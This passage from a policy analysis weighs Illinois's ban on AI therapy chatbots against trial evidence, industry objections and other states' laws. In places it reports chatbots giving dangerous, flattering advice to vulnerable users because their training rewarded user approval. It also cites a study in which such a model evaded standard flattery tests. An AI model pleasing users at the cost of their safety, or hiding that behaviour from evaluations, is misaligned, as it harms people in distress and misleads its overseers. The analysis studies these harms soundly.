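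A collection of this kind can show that something happens, but not how often, because newspapers rarely report uneventful conversations and nobody has counted the total. It also cannot show how chatbots compare with human therapists, who make mistakes too, or with no help at all. That comparison should include the trials that report benefits from some chatbots.

Morgan's statement that chatbots have given "dangerous, non-clinical advice" to people in need is therefore well supported, though he cited little of the evidence himself. His phrase "with increasing frequency" is harder to assess. He was describing how often people learned of the harm, and he was probably right, because news coverage was growing. This evidence does not show whether a given conversation is more or less likely to go wrong than it was in 2025.

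### Whether a licensing rule reaches the cause

The Act does not regulate how companies train their models. It bans them from offering therapy by chatbot, which removes some products that vulnerable people might rely on, but companies still have the same incentive to please users. Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots can have the same fault, and the Act may well not apply to them if their makers do not present them as therapy. Both incidents that NASW-Illinois used to argue for the law involved chatbots of this kind.

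The reviewers in Psychiatric Times give a commercial reason to expect this mismatch. They argue that the big technology companies have not built specialised psychiatric chatbots, partly because the market is small and they fear legal liability. The specialised products come from small startups, whose chatbots are less fluent and cannot compete. If that is right, a ban on therapy chatbots affects the small companies most, while most people in distress keep using the large companies' chatbots.

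The licensing rule addresses part of the danger. Pedro received bad advice because he treated what the chatbot said as absolute truth, and a chatbot that claims a doctorate and a licence number encourages that kind of trust. Stopping companies from calling a chatbot a therapist should make some people more sceptical of it, including people who would otherwise have followed its advice.

To regulate the training itself, a state would have to restrict the use of customers' approval as a reward, or require companies to test specifically for harm to vulnerable users. Ordinary safety tests might not be enough. In Williams and colleagues' study, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

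## Objections to the ban and the answers to them

Critics of the Act object that Illinois removed products designed for mental health, although many people cannot get a therapist, and left general-purpose chatbots alone. Few of them deny that chatbots can give dangerous advice. Several parties on both sides have a stake in the outcome. Slingshot AI sells a chatbot that the ban covers, the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson is developing another, and Hillman, who answered the critics most often, lobbies for social workers.

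### Losing help that people already use

Slingshot makes Ash, an app it marketed as "the first AI designed for therapy". Before the signing, its cofounder Neil Parikh told The Center Square that the bill would cut off about 1,500 people in Illinois. Some people have no insurance coverage for therapy, Parikh said, and others might have to drive two hours to find a therapist. He also complained that the bill did not address how companies should design safe systems.

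One Ash user made a similar case in a letter that the radio station Cities 92.9 published on its website. The writer's mother had died of cancer. Therapy and support groups had not been enough, because the grief often came at 2 a.m., when there was nobody to talk to. The letter repeats Parikh's figure of 1,500, so the writer had probably seen the company's arguments. The account is still useful because the writer had tried a therapist and wanted the chatbot for the hours between sessions.

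Hillman replied to Parikh that filling the gap with unaccountable bots is "a gamble with people's lives", since AI "doesn't escalate when someone's in crisis". He told Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, that offering a bot to people with suicidal thoughts because therapists are scarce was "such a privileged position". He also said that "not everybody who's feeling sad needs a therapist". That is true, but the Act also keeps therapy chatbots from people who are merely sad.

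Parikh, Hillman and Morgan all accept that there is a shortage in Illinois, though neither Parikh nor Hillman put a number on it in these exchanges. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Shastri that the shortage is nationwide, that care is expensive, and that even insured patients have uneven access to it. The disagreement is about whether a chatbot is better than nothing for people who go without care.

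### What the trials found

The best-known evidence comes from the 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth College. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people diagnosed with depression, generalized anxiety or an eating disorder used it through a smartphone app. Shastri reports that after eight weeks, users had meaningfully lower symptoms than non-users. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a blog post from a vendor that favors therapist-led tools, reports that symptoms fell by roughly 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating-disorder concerns. Some people improve over eight weeks without treatment, so the comparison with non-users matters more than these percentages.

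A person monitored every Therabot conversation and stepped in when a reply was harmful or departed from the evidence. The blog post reports 15 interventions over suicidal thoughts and 13 corrections of medical advice that the chatbot should not have given. That is a lot for 106 users, and it means the good results came from a chatbot under human supervision. Wright thought that chatbots built with experts and monitored by people could help before a crisis, but added, "That's not what's on the commercial market currently." Because the Act bans both supervised and unsupervised chatbots, the Therabot trial supports an exception for supervised ones better than it supports repeal.

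In a much larger trial, published in 2026 as *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to twelve weeks of a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Kai's users ended about two points lower than the waiting list on anxiety (measured on a 21-point scale) and on depression. The two groups did not differ in symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults* described the improvements as modest.

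Kai also outperformed group therapy on anxiety, but by almost the same margin as it outperformed the waiting list, which suggests that the group therapy did little or nothing for anxiety. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, limits the trial to people with mild-to-moderate distress. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to ConsultantLive (2026).

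Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, tested an AI-powered app in a trial with 1,964 Mexican women, whose distress ranged from mild to severe. Over six months, access to the app improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small but worthwhile effect, with no evidence of harm. Women with the app were also more likely to seek psychotherapy, contrary to the reasonable worry that people who get some relief from such apps will put off seeing a therapist.

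Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants. They found a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations for depression and none for anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots used prewritten replies, so the review is a poor guide to products like Ash, which generate new text. Slingshot has published a study of how people use Ash, but it had no comparison group. A consultant to Slingshot acknowledges in The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study* that such a study cannot show whether Ash made anyone better.

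The trials therefore support Parikh's claim that a chatbot can relieve mild or moderate symptoms, but the evidence is weaker if the claim is about Ash in particular. Hillman's fear concerns people in crisis, about whom these trials show much less. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give people on waiting lists either an unsupervised commercial chatbot or nothing, include those with severe symptoms, and count suicide attempts and hospital admissions. Because such events are rare, the study would need many thousands of participants. Morgan's HB 5003 would allow research only with licensed professionals involved, so that research would not answer the question about unsupervised apps.

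### General-purpose chatbots and renamed apps

Shastri reports that Illinois residents who download Ash see a message urging them to email their legislators. The message calls the law "misguided legislation" that bans apps like Ash and leaves the chatbots it was meant to regulate "free to cause harm". The Ash user makes the same objection in their letter. The objection is persuasive only if people who lose Ash turn to something like ChatGPT and ChatGPT is worse for them.

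Supporters mostly concede that the law has this gap. In *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, published by IGPA, a University of Illinois policy institute, the law professor calls the Act "an important first step" but notes that patients can still have therapy-like conversations with ChatGPT. Wright told Marketplace that, because of this gap, bans like the Illinois one miss one of the biggest issues in the field. Morgan said the law was aimed at businesses, not at people who confide in ChatGPT.

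The best reply from the ban's supporters is that a law can be worth having even if it prevents only some of the harm, and that other laws can deal with the rest. The Consumer Federation of America, which praised the Illinois ban, led a coalition that asked the attorneys general and licensing boards of every state to act under existing laws against therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. But this reply fails if the ban increases harm by moving people to more dangerous products.

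One small trial compared the two kinds of chatbot. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, to ChatGPT, or to no treatment for three weeks. Both chatbots reduced depression by a little under half a standard deviation on one questionnaire, but not significantly on a second. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being, and ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT.

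If ChatGPT helps as much as a purpose-built app, people who lose Ash may lose little, but it is also less clear what the state gains by banning only one of them. The trial provides little evidence about safety, since it excluded people in psychiatric treatment and had only 44 participants in the ChatMind group. Neither chatbot had a human supervisor, but ChatMind redirected users who mentioned self-harm or suicide to helplines, so Hillman's claim that AI "doesn't escalate" is too sweeping.

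The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a better argument in *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So*. It argues that people will use AI for therapeutic conversation whether or not professionals take part, so the law should let professionals take part. The Act rules this out, even though a therapist is the person most likely to notice bad advice. Mario Treto Jr., the head of IDFPR, told Shastri that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now". That is a good reason not to leave a client alone with a chatbot, but it does not answer R Street, which proposes that a therapist supply what the chatbot lacks.

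Companies may also try to escape the ban by changing how they describe their products. Earkick used to call its chatbot "Your empathetic AI counselor". In September 2025 it switched to "chatbot for self care", and it kept the app available in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told Shastri that much about the Illinois law was "very muddy" and said "we're not diagnosing".

The Act defines therapy so broadly that the company could not avoid the ban just by not diagnosing users. The self-help exemption would be a better defence, if a chatbot can count as self-help material. Rinehart (2025) raises the same difficulty about mood-tracking journals and general-purpose chatbots that respond with empathy in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*. Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks the Act gives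 regulators little guidance on such cases. IDFPR could provide more by publishing its interpretation or by bringing a case against an app that has dropped the word "therapy" but still behaves like a therapist.

The effects reporters described in 2025 came from companies' own decisions. Ash closed to new Illinois users within two weeks of the signing, and Gerke took such withdrawals as a sign that the law was working. She also doubted that a maximum fine of $10,000 would deter companies. The total fine would depend on how IDFPR counts violations. The maximum would be $15 million if each of Ash's 1,500 Illinois users were one violation, but only $10,000 if the whole service were a single violation. Slingshot could easily afford the smaller fine, as Axios' *Tech firms, states look to rein in AI chatbots' mental health advice* (2025) put its funding at $93 million.

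Researchers could find out whether the ban pushes people towards ChatGPT without running a large trial. They could ask Ash's former Illinois users what they did next, and compare their answers with those of people in a neighboring state who stopped using the app for other reasons. If most of the Illinois users moved to a general-purpose chatbot, that would establish half of Slingshot's argument, but the company would still have to show that they were worse off using it.

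### Psychiatrists and the consent rule

Travis Gilly, of the Real Safety AI Foundation, credits Illinois with a demanding standard of consent but objects that the legislature exempted physicians from it (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under the Act, a psychiatric nurse needs the client's written consent to record a session for an AI tool, but a psychiatrist does not.

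Gilly argues that the legislature chose this exemption knowingly and that no other law makes up for it. The bill's history fits the first claim, since an amendment removed physicians from Morgan's original text. Gilly also cites a finding that patients' agreement to AI note-taking fell from 81.6% to 55.3% when they learned what the tool was, where the audio went and which companies had a commercial interest.

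The Act covers nurses and psychologists even though they answer to licensing boards, so physicians' accountability to their own board is a weak defense of their exemption. Gilly's criticism weakens Morgan's claim, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy*, that under the bill treatment plans "remain transparent between the client and professional", but it does not apply to the ban on therapy chatbots. A survey of what Illinois psychiatrists and therapists tell patients before recording them would show how much the exemption matters in practice.

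### Patient safety or protection for a profession

Rinehart concluded from IDFPR's remark about "protecting the jobs" of behavioral health providers that the ban "isn't purely about patient safety," and placed the Act among AI laws that mix safety with economic protectionism. Rinehart attributes the remark to Governor Pritzker, but it comes from IDFPR's part of the release. The stronger evidence for Rinehart's view is the role of NASW-Illinois, which initiated the bill and supplied many of the stories behind it. Shastri adds that Hillman also lobbied for the Nevada ban.

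The usual case for licensing rests on protecting clients, not therapists' incomes. Clients cannot easily judge a therapist's competence in advance, and bad therapy can do damage before they notice. The state therefore checks therapists' training before allowing them to practise, instead of relying only on discipline and malpractice claims afterwards. Gerke points out that chatbots go through no such vetting and that nobody knows whether they are safe or work as intended. Wright, quoted in Axios, is concerned that misrepresentation endangers the public by implying expertise "that isn't really there".

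The Act offers mixed evidence about whether it was meant to protect therapists' jobs. It limits how therapists may use AI, which a law written only for their benefit would be unlikely to do, and it leaves clergy and peer supporters free to help people without a licence. But therapists who could hand routine conversations to software could see more clients, and the state would then need fewer therapists, so even the limits on therapists may protect jobs. Jacobson told Shastri that Illinois had no clear pathway for showing that an app is safe and effective. If apps cannot qualify for a licence, requiring one protects the therapists who already have it, whatever the legislature intended.

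The safety argument could still be right, and Morgan based his case on patients. A fairly simple test of which concern matters more to the profession would be to offer NASW-Illinois a route to approval for any chatbot that matches licensed therapists on safety and results in independent trials. If the association refused, patient safety would be a poor explanation for the refusal. Shastri reports that regulators and advocates of the laws say they are open to changes.

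### Utah's rules and the bans in other states

Utah's HB 452, passed a few months before Illinois acted, regulates mental-health chatbots instead of banning them. It requires reminders that the user is talking to a machine, protects users' health information and restricts advertising. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* explains that a company accused of breaking the law has a defence if it has documented how it developed the chatbot and filed a policy with the state. The policy must ensure that a licensed therapist was involved in development and review, and that the company puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement and profit.

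The last requirement comes closer than anything in the Illinois Act to addressing the cause of Pedro's bad advice, which was training that rewarded a chatbot for pleasing its users. Jacobson told Axios that an outright ban "really squashes development in the space". But he also thought existing rules gave the leading chatbot companies no incentive to make their products safe for mental-health use, and that fixing this might take a new oversight institution. Reason's *Maybe AI Therapists Will Suck. That Doesn't Mean We Should Ban Them* takes the more libertarian view that people can doubt AI therapy and still oppose sweeping restrictions on it.

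Morgan's side has a good answer to the objection that disclosure would be enough. Users who see a notice may know they are talking to a machine, but the notice does not make its advice any safer, and someone in crisis may follow the advice anyway. A policy filed by the company is also weaker protection than approval before sale, which drugs need. These arguments support keeping chatbots off the market only until they have passed a test.

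New York requires more than disclosure from companion chatbots but does not ban them. According to Quartz (2026), the chatbots must detect signs of self-harm and direct the user to a crisis hotline, and operators face fines of up to $15,000 a day. Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), although nine of the laws take effect only in 2027. Common provisions include crisis protocols and a ban on misrepresenting a chatbot as a licensed professional. These laws apply to some of the products that the Illinois Act probably does not cover.

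Other states have also copied the ban. In November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Nevada's governor had approved its ban in June 2025, before Pritzker signed, so five states followed Illinois. An app maker's list from October, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), has six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental-health chatbots. It includes Utah, which has no ban, and leaves out Colorado and Maine. Vermont acted despite a letter from ATA Action (2026), a telehealth lobby group, asking the governor for a veto. Colorado and Rhode Island are on Ruder's list and also among the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws, so a state can both ban therapy chatbots and regulate other chatbots.

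Comparing suicide rates or emergency visits between states with bans and states with disclosure rules probably would not show the effect of the specialised apps, because too few people use them. If Ash had 1,500 users in a state of more than twelve million people, its effect would be too small to detect in the statewide figures. A more useful test would be to give the chatbots on sale in Utah the same set of crisis conversations every few months and see whether they improve. If they did not, the case for a ban would be much stronger, but if they came to handle a crisis as reliably as licensed therapists, Illinois would have little reason to keep them out.
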